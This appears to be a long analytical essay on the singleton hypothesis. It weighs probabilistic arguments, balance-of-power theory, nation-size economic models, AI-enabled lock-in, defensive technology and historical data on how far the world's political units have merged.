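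They could also fail even when they agree about the facts. Suppose two rescue teams can each reach only one of two flooded villages, with 100 people waiting in each. If the teams go to different villages, they save 200 people, but if they go to the same one, they save 100. Teams that cannot communicate and choose at random will save 150 on average. Being more alike might make things worse, because two copies of the same AI, reasoning identically from the same information, might both go to the same village.

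Assadi says that a group whose members all share a goal cannot have a collective action problem in the strict sense, since nobody gains by letting the others down. He adds that its members could still have trouble sharing information or overseeing each other's work, and that these problems might be serious enough to leave the future uncoordinated. Forethought also accepts that a society could fail to bring about what nearly everyone in it wanted.

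People with the same impartial goal would act as a single decision-making agency only if they had a way to pool what they know and choose a plan, and followed the plan even when they would have chosen differently. This should be much easier for them than for rivals, because they would have no selfish reason to lie or cheat. But they would also have to know that they shared the goal. A selfish government could claim to be impartial, and neighbours who could not check the claim might keep their weapons as a precaution.

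People united by a shared goal would need some way to deal with anyone who stopped sharing it. A singleton must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy, and a population that only agrees today cannot do that if a small group can change its mind and build an army. The danger would grow if people could redesign their minds or create new minds.

Bostrom requires a self-enforcing code to coordinate world society. The same condition applies to shared values, although he does not repeat it for them. A world that met this condition would have common procedures for making decisions and some means of enforcing them, much as a union by treaty would. If values converged, people would agree on these arrangements more easily, but somebody would still have to set them up.

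## The argument that any lasting chance of unification is eventually realised

Conquest, treaties and the convergence of values could each fail for centuries without making a singleton impossible. If a singleton would last forever once formed, only one attempt would have to succeed. Earlier failures would only delay the result, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll a six.

To state the argument in its strongest form, suppose that in every century in which the world is divided, it has at least some minimum chance $p$ of uniting, and that a singleton never dissolves. Suppose also that nothing else, such as extinction, ends the plural order first. The chance that the world is still divided after $n$ centuries is then at most

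$$(1-p)^n,$$

which gets closer and closer to zero as $n$ grows, however small $p$ is. If $p$ is 10 per cent, the world has at most a 35 per cent chance of still being divided after ten centuries and a 4 per cent chance after thirty.

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a random process never leaves after entering it. The argument treats a singleton as an absorbing state and a plural order as a state that the world can leave. It does not depend on how the world unites, or on unification being likely soon. Someone who rules out a singleton this century could accept every premise, and would then have to conclude that one is certain to form eventually.

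### Who has argued this

Writers on the singleton hypothesis mostly leave this argument implicit. In 2005 Bostrom predicted that a singleton would form and suggested that it might be permanent, but he did not use its possible permanence to support the prediction.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt came closest to stating this argument explicitly, in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). He expects the world to pass through five stages, the first four of which are each unstable for a different reason. When states recognise no right of others to exist, the strong conquer the weak and equals exhaust each other. When they recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, better weapons make the wars costlier and people grow less willing to die in them. States that have given up war still have no protection against one that turns aggressive, so they promise to defend one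 another.

Wendt calls the last step, from mutual defence to a world state, the most difficult in his argument. He expects it mainly because a member of a voluntary system can always leave, rearm and stop respecting the others' rights. The great powers have the most to lose from a world state, but he expects the spread of destructive weapons to make even them too insecure to hold out. He argues that the world may slip back to an earlier stage but will eventually move forward again, because that stage is unstable too. In 2003 he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt 2015), he said 100 or 200 years, and added that nothing in his argument depended on the date.

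Wendt's world state needs to control only organised violence and could leave taxation to its members, so it might not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. He also relies on more than chance, because he thinks people and groups will keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, and that this struggle pushes the world towards union. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), a reply in the *European Journal of International Relations*, objects that his argument both neglects human choice and relies on it. The argument from chance is less exposed to this objection, because it allows for people choosing differently every time, as long as the chance that they will choose union does not fade away.

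Two other works discuss how the world could enter a lasting state, but don't predict that it will be unified. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, define a persistent state as a set of conditions that, once reached, can be expected to last for an extremely long time. They argue that present choices can affect the far future if they influence which persistent state the world enters. Their examples include human extinction and rule by a superintelligent AI. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. A singleton is only one possible outcome, and according to MacAskill, a permanent balance of power is another.

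### If the chance stays the same

The argument is easier to test in continuous time. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate of unification is a constant $h$, the chance that a singleton has formed by year $t$ is

$$1 - e^{-ht}.$$

Nobody has measured $h$, so the rates here are illustrative. At 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance of unification is less than 10 per cent after a century, 63 per cent after 1,000 years and 95 per cent after 3,000. Even at one in a million a year, the chance reaches 95 per cent after 3 million years. Forethought expects the Earth to remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

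The hazard has not always been 0.1 per cent. If it had been, the chance of getting through the last 5,000 years without a singleton would have been less than 1 per cent, yet Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The obvious explanation is that for most of that time nobody could have governed the whole world, so the hazard was close to zero and has since risen. It may rise further, but since it has changed this much already, it could also fall.

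Recent decades provide little evidence about slow rates of unification. In 1950 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation reduced to barbarism, or the world under one government. The online magazine UnHerd pointed out in 2021 that none of these had happened. If Russell was 95 per cent confident, he was assuming a combined hazard of about 6 per cent a year, and at that rate the chance of reaching 2026 without any of the three would have been about 1 per cent. With an annual hazard of unification of 0.1 per cent, the chance that no singleton would have formed in the same 76 years is 93 per cent.

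### If the chance fades

A chance that never reaches zero can still fail to make an event certain. If the hazard changes over time, what matters is its total over the whole future:

$$P(\text{a singleton ever forms}) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\int_0^\infty h(t)\,dt\right).$$

The probability that a singleton ever forms is 1 only if the integral of the hazard over time is infinite. If the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every 200 years, the integral is $0.001 \times 200 / \ln 2$, or about 0.29, and the probability is about 25 per cent. More than half of that probability falls within the first 200 years. A world that stayed divided for 1,000 years would have less than a 1 per cent chance of ever uniting, although unification would never become impossible.

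The outcome depends greatly on how quickly the hazard falls. If it dropped to half its starting value after 200 years, a third after 400, a quarter after 600 and so on, its integral over time would be infinite and a singleton would be certain eventually. But the chance would take about 640 million years to reach 95 per cent, and the Earth might no longer be habitable by then.

One reason to expect the hazard to fall is technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can. Each major invention gives somebody a chance to pull far ahead, and there would be no more of them after maturity. Forethought adds that very capable AI would help leaders predict disasters and avoid mistakes, so they would be less likely to lose power by accident. If defence also had a lasting advantage over attack, even a much stronger power might be unable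 to conquer its neighbours.

Borders may also become more settled. Wendt observes that two centuries ago states routinely tried to conquer each other, while today almost everyone considers conquest illegitimate. He takes this as progress towards a world state, but rejecting conquest also removes one of the oldest ways of creating larger states. A government whose neighbours respect its borders also has less reason to give up its independence for protection.

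However, politics might keep changing after technological maturity. Assadi suggests that rapid change has protected inefficient institutions, because the conditions that favour one way of organising a society do not last long enough for it to spread everywhere. If technology stopped changing, competition would have time to eliminate them. The most successful kind of state might then absorb the rest, or every surviving state might adopt the same practices and none would gain on the others. Assadi thinks the second outcome could be a stable equilibrium that lasts indefinitely.

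New movements are another reason to doubt that the hazard will fall to zero. Assadi imagines somebody in the year 600 asking whether one state would ever control all of the Middle East and North Africa. The natural candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires, and anyone who considered only those two would have missed the rise of Islam. If surprises on this scale always remain possible, the hazard may have a minimum above zero. Any permanent minimum of this kind, however small, would restore the original conclusion.

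Probably no one today can know whether such a floor exists. Someone who gave equal odds to a permanent floor and to a hazard that halves every 200 years should put the chance of a singleton at about 63 per cent, the average of 100 and 25. This would be "more likely true than not", but the figure depends on how likely a floor is.

The hazard could also rise sharply before it falls. MacAskill expects that if AI causes explosive technological progress, one country or alliance will become far more powerful than the rest. If that raised the hazard to 1 per cent a year for 50 years, after which new defences made unification impossible, the chance of a singleton would be about 39 per cent. The long-run argument would then add nothing to the case for a singleton, because all of that chance would come from those 50 years.

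### If singletons break up

The argument also changes if singletons sometimes dissolve. Suppose that a divided world unites at a rate of $h$ and that a singleton breaks up at a rate of $d$. The share of time that the world spends under a singleton in the long run is

$$\frac{h}{h+d}.$$

If $h$ is 0.1 per cent a year and $d$ is 0.3 per cent, that share is 25 per cent. The world would typically be divided for about 1,000 years, united for about 333, and then divided again.

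The singleton hypothesis would still be true in this world, but anyone who expected a singleton to be humanity's final condition would be wrong three quarters of the time.

Wendt asks whether the world is heading for a fixed point or for an endless cycle in which world states form and collapse. He accepts that an outside shock could temporarily break up a world state, and thinks a despotic one would be unstable because its subjects would keep demanding equal recognition. But he expects that a world state would last if it recognised its members as equals, because they would have no comparable reason to leave. On this view, whether the final stage is permanent depends on what kind of world state forms, and a conqueror might create a despotic one.

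A defender could reply that the argument holds even if most singletons fail, as long as a few are permanent. If one singleton in 20 lasted forever and the rest broke up at the same rate as before, the world would need 20 attempts on average to produce a permanent one. With 1,000 years of division before each attempt and 333 years of rule by each of the 19 failures, that would take about 26,000 years, which is very short compared with the time the Earth has left.

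A singleton might also become permanent gradually. MacAskill describes a government that can keep power for only ten years, but uses them to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per stage, the government will almost certainly fall eventually, even though each stage is twice as long as the one before. If the risk halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

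A singleton also does not have to last forever to dominate the future. Greaves and MacAskill's persistent states need only be expected to last a very long time. If a singleton lasted 10 million years on average and each period of division lasted 1,000 years, the world would be united 99.99 per cent of the time. The mathematics cannot show whether a singleton could last that long, because that depends on how it would be governed and defended.

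### If something else happens first

In the argument so far, a plural order can end only through unification. It could also end if intelligent life dies out, or if groups travel so far apart that no authority could ever reach them all. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives both as examples of lock-in. In the second, many independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions, and coordinating them becomes permanently impossible.

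Let the hazard rates of unification, extinction and irreversible dispersal be $h_U$, $h_E$ and $h_D$. If all three are constant and each outcome is permanent, the chance that unification comes first is

$$\frac{h_U}{h_U + h_E + h_D}.$$

Suppose the yearly chance of unification is 0.1 per cent, of extinction 0.05 per cent and of dispersal 0.15 per cent. The overall chance of a singleton is then one third, of dispersal one half and of extinction one sixth. The world would almost certainly reach one of the three eventually, with a 95 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years.

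Raising all three rates tenfold would make the outcome arrive ten times sooner but would not change the odds, which depend only on the ratios between the rates. A singleton is more likely than not only if the rate of unification is greater than the other two combined, so evidence that unification is possible, or even quite likely within a few thousand years, isn't enough.

The hypothesis concerns all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so human extinction may not completely rule out a singleton. Greaves and MacAskill consider it extremely unlikely that humanity would evolve again. But MacAskill says in his 2025 essay that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. If every extinction had a 50 per cent chance of being followed by a new civilisation with the same odds as ours, the chance of a singleton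 would rise from 33 to about 36 per cent. The increase is small because extinction accounts for only a sixth of the outcomes.

The same technologies that might keep a singleton in power could also make a plural order permanent, without anybody leaving Earth. Forethought describes how a government could give an AGI the job of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the AGI in several places, and regularly compare the working versions with the original to check that their goals had not changed. Several countries could each do this within their own borders, and if none of them could conquer the others, all of them might last indefinitely.

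Countries could also use AGI to enforce a permanent treaty, but a broad enough treaty would itself be a singleton, as with treaty bots. A clearer counterexample is a world in which each power is secure behind its own defences and can ignore the others.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an AGI-based institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it started with unchallenged military and economic power. Such an institution could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building rival institutions or leaving for uncontrolled parts of space. This is a claim about feasibility, not likelihood. It supports the premise that a singleton could be close to permanent, but assumes that one power is already dominant. Before then, several institutions could be trying to make themselves permanent, and each that succeeded would make unification harder.

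### Which order is harder to leave

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose that a singleton always has some minimum chance of breaking up, and that the powers that emerge from it have some minimum chance of making themselves permanently secure. If nothing else intervenes, a permanent plural order is then certain in the long run, for the same reason that a singleton was certain in the original version. Neither version provides evidence for its assumption about which order is permanent.

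The argument does establish that a sceptic can't reject the singleton hypothesis just by showing that unification is unlikely this century or that every attempt so far has failed. The sceptic has to give some reason why the chance of unification would fade, why the world would spend most of its time divided even if singletons sometimes formed, or why something else would happen first.

Defenders of the hypothesis can't rely on the length of the future alone. Over a long enough period, the world will spend most of its time in whichever condition, unified or divided, is harder to leave. If singletons and periods of division both lasted 10 million years on average, the world would be unified only half the time.

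Wendt argues that those who doubt a world state is inevitable must explain why states would stop merging, perhaps when only two are left to balance each other for eternity. He finds this implausible. But the world could spend most of its future divided even if no such balance were permanent, as long as periods of division lasted longer on average than singletons did.

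## The case that many independent powers will persist

People who expect the world to stay divided usually point to forces that grow stronger as unification gets closer. A state nearing supremacy alarms all the others, and the more people it takes in, the harder it is to please them all. Conquest may also take far more strength than resistance. If these forces last, a divided world could be more stable than a unified one.

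### Balancing against the strongest

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, gave balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states from one another, so each must look after its own survival. When one state becomes strong enough to threaten the rest, they build up their own forces or combine against it. Waltz argued that lesser states, if free to choose, join the weaker side, because a state that helped the strongest power win would then be at its mercy.

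A balance of power can persist even if no state wants one, because states would still block each other even if every one of them wanted to rule the world.

Waltz thought balancing would occur wherever there was no higher authority and the states wanted to survive. Those two conditions explain why states try to balance, but success requires more. Let $s$ be the leader's share of the world's military strength, and let $f$ be the fraction of the remaining strength that joins the coalition against it. The coalition is stronger than the leader if

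$$f(1-s) > s, \quad\text{or}\quad s < \frac{f}{1+f}.$$

If every other state joins a coalition against the leader, the leader needs more than half of the world's strength to prevail. If only half of the remaining strength joins, more than a third is enough. States have reasons to stay out, because a successful coalition protects them whether or not they contribute. The leader can also reassure some of them, or defeat them one at a time.

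The coalition must also form in time. Waltz expected states to copy the methods of their most successful rivals, which would normally keep them roughly level. Copying takes years, and an AI project that pulled ahead in months might win before anyone had copied it.

The theory predicts only that no state will defeat all the others, not that small states will survive, so the number of states could fall to two without contradicting it. Wendt doubted that a balance between two states could last, but Waltz thought that a world with two great powers was the most stable kind, because each has one serious rival to watch and doesn't have to depend on allies. However, if one of the two fell behind, there would be no third power to rescue it.

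### Why states stop growing

A world state might fail to form even without armed resistance, because people might prefer smaller countries. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore developed this idea in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). Large countries are cheaper to run per person, since more taxpayers share the cost of the courts, the currency and the army. But everyone in a country has to live under the same laws and policies, which suit fewer people as the population becomes more varied.

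*Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2000) sets out a later version of the model. The world is a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it. A person's position represents both where they live and what they want from a government. Each government sits in the middle of its country and costs $K$, whatever the country's size. Everyone in a country pays the same tax, and each person loses $g$ for every unit of distance from their government.

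If the world has $N$ countries of equal size, each person pays $KN$ in tax, and the average distance to the government is $1/(4N)$. The average cost per person is therefore

$$KN + \frac{g}{4N}.$$

Minimising this gives the efficient number of countries:

$$N_{\text{efficient}} = \sqrt{\frac{g}{4K}}.$$

The stable number is the one that survives voting. At that number, any proposal to add or remove a country meets a majority against it in at least one of the countries affected. If there is no conflict between countries, Alesina and Spolaore find that this number, rounded to a whole one, is

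$$N_{\text{stable}} = \sqrt{\frac{g}{2K}}.$$

This is about 41 per cent higher than the efficient number. To see why voters choose too many countries, suppose that a world state holds a vote on splitting in two. The split would raise everyone's tax by $K$. The half of the population who live furthest from the capital would be closer to a government by a quarter of the line's length. Everyone else would gain less, and people near the old capital would end up further away, so the average gain is only an eighth. The world state is therefore better on average whenever $K$ is more than $g/8$, but a majority will vote to leave it unless $K$ is more than $g/4$.

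In principle, the people near the capital could pay the others to stay. *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore 2022) notes that payments based purely on political preferences seem to be rare. They can be expensive, promises to make them can be hard to believe, and sometimes they would require poor regions to pay rich ones.

If today's roughly 200 states were the stable number, $g/K$ would be about 80,000. For voters to accept a single state, this ratio would have to fall to 4, a 20,000-fold drop. A hundredfold drop would still leave 20 states.

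These figures depend heavily on the model. In *Globalization and Political Geography*, Etro (2003) let governments choose how much to spend instead of fixing the cost. The best number of countries is then proportional to the cost of disagreement rather than to its square root, so going from 200 countries to one would require that cost to fall about 200-fold. Stable countries can also be too large in this model if the goods that governments provide are poor substitutes for private ones. In either model, for the world to become one country, people would have to want much more similar things from government, or the things that countries pay for jointly would have to become much more expensive.

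Danger provides another way to reach one. Let $p$ be the chance that two people from different countries come into conflict when they meet, and $e$ the resources each has at stake. The stable number then becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{g-pe}{2K}},$$

and voters prefer one state to two if $g - pe$ is less than $4K$. If enough is at stake, they will choose a world state even if government costs almost nothing, because people in larger countries meet fewer foreigners and pay less each for defence. This supports Bostrom's expectation that danger will increase support for a union. It also means that a union could lose its support if people stopped fearing one another. Alesina and Spolaore used the model to explain why the end of the Cold War coincided with the break-up of countries, and why local conflicts did not become rarer. Smaller countries have more foreigners to fight.

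### Trade and self-government

Trade weakens one of the main reasons for having a large country. *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, by Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, explains that a country's borders determine the size of its market when trade is restricted. Under free trade, even a small linguistic or ethnic group can govern itself and sell to the whole world. Economic integration, which can look like a step towards a world state, may therefore make political union less necessary.

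Globalisation has not always increased the number of countries. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, note that the number fell from 125 to 54 during the first wave of globalisation, between 1830 and 1914, and rose to more than 190 during the second, which began in 1950. They suggest that states first expanded, often through conquest, to remove borders that hampered trade, and later formed economic unions instead. On this account, trade favours small countries only when they can rely on access to foreign markets without conquering them. If trade broke down into hostile blocs, large countries would regain some of their advantage.

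One large gap in the argument from country size is that its voting model assumes nobody can force people to belong to a country, so it explains little about conquest. Differences between populations still make conquest less attractive. Spolaore reports evidence that countries are more likely to fight each other when their populations are culturally close, and suggests that rulers are less eager to seize land whose people would be hard to govern. A conqueror with an army of loyal machines might not be deterred by this difficulty.

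The other gap is that a singleton could leave most laws to its regions and keep only the powers it needed to prevent rebellion and settle major disputes. People would then have to agree about far less, and $g$ would be much smaller. But local self-government gives a region the institutions it needs to leave. Some scholars think federal arrangements helped break up Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. In a model of Spolaore's, extensive decentralisation makes secession less attractive, but limited decentralisation can make it more attractive.

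### Whether copied minds remove the limits

Organisations stop growing when the cost of supervising their members outweighs the savings from size. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that better management may explain why organisations have grown so much in the past few centuries. Although he is a leading advocate of the view that many powers will persist, he thinks that futarchy, his proposal for letting betting markets guide decisions, could extend this growth to bigger alliances "or even a world government".

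The superorganisms that Bostrom discussed in 2014, which are groups of uploads, would be a more radical change. Shulman (2010) explains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* why they might be productive. An employer could save a worker's mind when it was fresh and alert, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might increase output several times over. The employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies and use the most successful copy as the template for the next generation.

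Most people would object to being deleted, but a mind that cared only about its group, or that thought it survived as long as a copy did, would not. Shulman expects groups of such minds to outcompete ordinary workers, and expects faster growth in countries that allow them than in countries that don't.

Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival completely but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could regard it as routine because it could use what it had captured to build new hardware and then replace the lost copies.

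The programmer Wei Dai has made a similar argument about AI. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) observed that two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to keep employees working for the company's goals. Two AIs might merge more easily by creating a third AI to replace them. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) went further and argued that copies of one AGI could run an entire economy. The copies would have the same values, so they could ask each other for information and trust the answers. A country that put all its productive resources under one AGI might then outcompete the rest.

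Dai thinks an AGI could grow larger than one of Shulman's superorganisms because its copies could learn different jobs and keep the same values. A group that uses the best human mind for each job will contain minds with different values, since the best lawyer and the best engineer are probably different people.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that large companies also struggle because their plans are too complicated for any employee to understand, and that loyalty would not solve this. He later agreed that conflicts of interest were probably the larger problem. As a solution, Dai proposed letting each division operate like a separate company, with a head office that steps in only when coordination is worth the trouble. Dai also acknowledged, as a reason for caution, that many Western intellectuals had once expected on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform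 markets.

Even if copying removes nearly all the costs inside an organisation, it doesn't directly affect the limit on country size in Alesina and Spolaore's model, which comes from differences among citizens rather than officials. A world state with perfectly loyal officials would still have to choose one policy for citizens who want different things. Copying might even favour small countries. If it made government a hundred times cheaper to run, $K$ would fall to a hundredth of its current value and the stable number of countries would rise tenfold.

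The result might be different if copies replaced the citizens as well. Suppose two countries of equal size each fill themselves with copies who want exactly what their own government provides. Uniting under a government halfway between them would move everyone a quarter of the line away from the policies they want. Union would then be worthwhile only if $K$ were more than $g/4$, whereas in the original, mixed population it was worthwhile on average when $K$ was more than $g/8$. The countries have more to lose by uniting because copying has made each one more uniform without bringing the two closer. A world with one lineage of copies would not have this disagreement, but one group would first have to replace all the others.

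Copying might help more by making agreements easier to enforce. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies from each country. The inspectors would run inside a program that protected them from tampering, and could send only short, public messages, to prevent them from passing on secrets in code. The program would regularly return them to an earlier saved state, so they would forget what they had seen. A country could then admit foreign inspectors without helping its enemies plan an attack. Shulman thinks a larger version of this system could unite many superorganisms in a singleton while each kept its own values.

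### When the weak can ignore the strong

A country does not need allies if attackers need much more strength than defenders do. Suppose that an attacker needs $R$ times the defender's strength to win. A country with a share $s$ of the world's strength can then hold out against everyone else combined if

$$s > \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

Suppose an attacker needs $R$ times a defender's strength to win. To hold out against the rest of the world combined, a state needs a quarter of the world's strength if $R$ is 3, but only 1 per cent if $R$ is 99. A high $R$ also makes it easier for other states to balance against a leader. If $R$ is 1, a leader with a third of the world's strength could beat a coalition with half of the remaining strength. If $R$ is 3, the leader needs 60 per cent.

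Assadi gives the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, as a possible historical example. For a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach the most remote islands, so the sea protected the islanders' way of life without any effort on their part. This protection lasted only until outsiders built better ships.

A fixed defensive advantage can also stop protecting a country even if warfare doesn't change. If two countries start out equally strong and one's strength grows 2 percentage points a year faster, it will be 99 times as strong as the other after about 230 years. Defence can protect weak countries permanently only if the difference in growth ends or $R$ keeps rising.

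In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that the balance between attack and defence depends on how much both sides invest, as well as on which weapons they have. When two small armies face each other across a long border, the attacker can go through a gap, but if both armies grow much larger, the defender can cover the whole border. Extra investment by both sides may therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

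They applied the same reasoning to computer security. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find any given one. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable ones. At 50 per cent this rises to 25, but at 90 per cent it is back to 9, and at 99 per cent it is about 1. AI that searched software very thoroughly could therefore make it safer, even if attackers had the same AI. This assumes that the defender repairs flaws promptly and does not keep adding new ones, and that both sides invest equally. A weak country may be unable to afford equal investment unless it can buy or copy a stronger country's defences.

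In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for a deliberate effort to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He called this approach "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". He hoped it would let people survive dangerous technology without concentrating power in a world government or a single AI project.

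One objection is that defensive technologies may not arrive in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if superintelligence were only a few years away. As a last resort, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so that nobody could use it to favour one country. The major powers would still have to accept shared control over their most important technology, and a defensive advantage was supposed to make that kind of agreement unnecessary.

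It can also be hard to tell which technologies favour independence. A missile shield is defensive, but if only the strongest power had one, weaker nuclear states would lose their deterrent. Vaccines and secure software are better candidates because they help protect a country without making its neighbours easier to conquer, though they wouldn't stop an invasion.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi considers defensive advantage one of three things that could prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could ban harmful practices that give a competitive advantage, and strong coordination among independent powers could do the same. A strong enough defensive advantage would make both unnecessary. Assadi finds it hard to see how the world could avoid an evolutionary future without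 at least one of the three.

Today's world has none of them in full, yet many countries keep rules that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, Assadi says, they often regulate nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He thinks the freedom to keep such rules may be temporary. People now have far more wealth than they need to survive, so they can afford some inefficiency. That surplus could disappear if economic growth reached its limits and the population kept rising.

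If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of the three conditions, its probability is at least

$$P(\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G \text{ or } C),$$

where $G$ is a world government, $C$ is strong coordination and $D$ is a strong defensive advantage. Assadi does not offer an estimate. His point is that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility. To get the probability below 1 per cent, a person who was equally confident in each condition would have to give it at least a 79 per cent chance of holding, even after the ones before it had failed.

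The scheme can also be used to estimate the chance that independent powers will persist. If the three probabilities in the formula are 50, 60 and 70 per cent (invented figures), the chance of a world government is 50 per cent, of strong coordination without one 20 per cent, of defensive advantage alone 9 per cent, and of an evolutionary future 21 per cent. The last two add up to a 30 per cent chance that independent powers persist, at least for as long as competition among them produces no single winner. Strong coordination could count as either a singleton or a plural order, depending on whether members could leave.

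## What the record shows about the growth of political units

People once lived in small independent bands, and most now live in larger political units, so the forces that keep powers apart do not always prevail. Bostrom took this historical trend from *Nonzero*, in which Robert Wright argued that human history has a direction.

Wright's title comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins another loses, while in a non-zero-sum game both can gain by cooperating. Wright argues that new technology keeps creating opportunities for people to gain by cooperating, and that larger organisations form to collect the gains. One of his examples is the Shoshone of western North America, who spent much of the year in family groups. Their rabbit nets were hundreds of feet long and took many families to use, so during a hunt they accepted a leader, the "rabbit boss". Writing, money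 and railways made cooperation worthwhile on a much larger scale. War had a similar effect, because people with a common enemy gain by joining forces.

But the gains alone do not produce a larger organisation. In the 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Carneiro describes the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who farmed more productively than the Inca but lived in one independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca empire had some ten million. Carneiro thinks the difference arose from whether the losers of a war could leave. A defeated village in the Amazon could move and clear another patch of forest. On the coast of Peru, where narrow fertile valleys run through desert, the losers had to stay and submit. Villages there merged into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms into states.

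### Counting polities and measuring empires

Carneiro estimates that the number of independent polities peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, and that 193 remained in 2005. Before the peak, the number had risen for thousands of years because growing villages kept splitting. All the early figures are guesses based on the likely population and group size.

Historians know more about the largest empires. Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires*, listed the areas of the world's three largest states every 50 or 100 years from 3000 BC. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used such data, mostly from historical atlases, to estimate how divided the whole world was. Rein Taagepera, a political scientist, calculated an "effective number" of polities, which gives large ones more weight:

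$$N = \frac{A^2}{\sum_i A_i^2}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the area of each polity and $A$ is all the land outside Antarctica, 133 million square kilometres. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land, $N$ is 3, so the world is about as divided as if three equal states held it. Very small polities hardly affect the result, which is useful because little is known about most of them. Taagepera also calculated $N$ from populations instead of areas.

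Measured by area, the effective number of political units fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. The first figure is a very rough estimate that assumes groups of about ten people, each group using 100 square kilometres. Taagepera says the true figure could have been a tenth as large.

Much of the later fall in the number of political units came in three bursts. Egypt united around 3000 BC. Around 600 BC, Persia learned to give distant governors real power without losing control of them, partly by using relay stations to speed up messages. After about 1600, European empires spread overseas, and the telegraph later helped hold them together. *More People, Fewer States*, a 2024 book by Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok, links all three to faster messages, carried first by runners, then riders, and finally modern engineering.

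### How the answer depends on the measure

The table compares five measures. The count of 54 states in 1914 comes from Gancia and colleagues. The other historical figures come from Carneiro, Taagepera, or simple arithmetic on Taagepera's data.

| Measure | Early figure | Most concentrated | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent polities | about 500,000 (1500 BC) | 54 (1914) | about 200 |
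| Largest state's share of land | 0.2% (Egypt, 3000 BC) | 26% (British Empire, 1925) | 13% (Russia) |
| Most populous state's share of people | about 7% (Egypt, 3000 BC) | 37% (China, 1800) | about 18% (India) |
| Effective number by area | perhaps 1,000,000 | 9 (1925) | 24 (1995) |
| Effective number by population | about 1,000 | about 5 (AD 100, and after 1800) | 15 (1995) |

On every measure, the world is much more politically concentrated than it was at the start of the record, but less so than at its peak. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Most of the new members were once parts of colonial empires or of states that broke up, such as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

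The population figures fit Bostrom's hypothesis least well. Taagepera found that the effective number by population had shown no lasting trend since about AD 100, when Han China and Rome together already ruled a large part of humanity. Since then, empires have taken in much more of the world's land but have not brought a larger share of its people under one government. *More People, Fewer States* does report a long rise in the most populous state's share of both people and land, but both shares have fallen since around 1800.

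Of the measures Bostrom lists, only international organisation has clearly grown since 1945. States now have standing bodies for trade, health, aviation and much else, and nearly all states belong to the United Nations. But members remain independent, and new states have usually joined these bodies soon after independence, so cooperation and the number of independent states have grown together.

### The Mongol and British empires

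The Mongol empire covered about 24 million square kilometres in 1309, or 18 per cent of the world's land, and the British Empire reached 35 million in 1925. Russia, the largest state today, covers 17 million. Canada, China and the United States cover between 9 and 10 million each. On these figures, the largest political unit today is about half the size of the largest a century ago.

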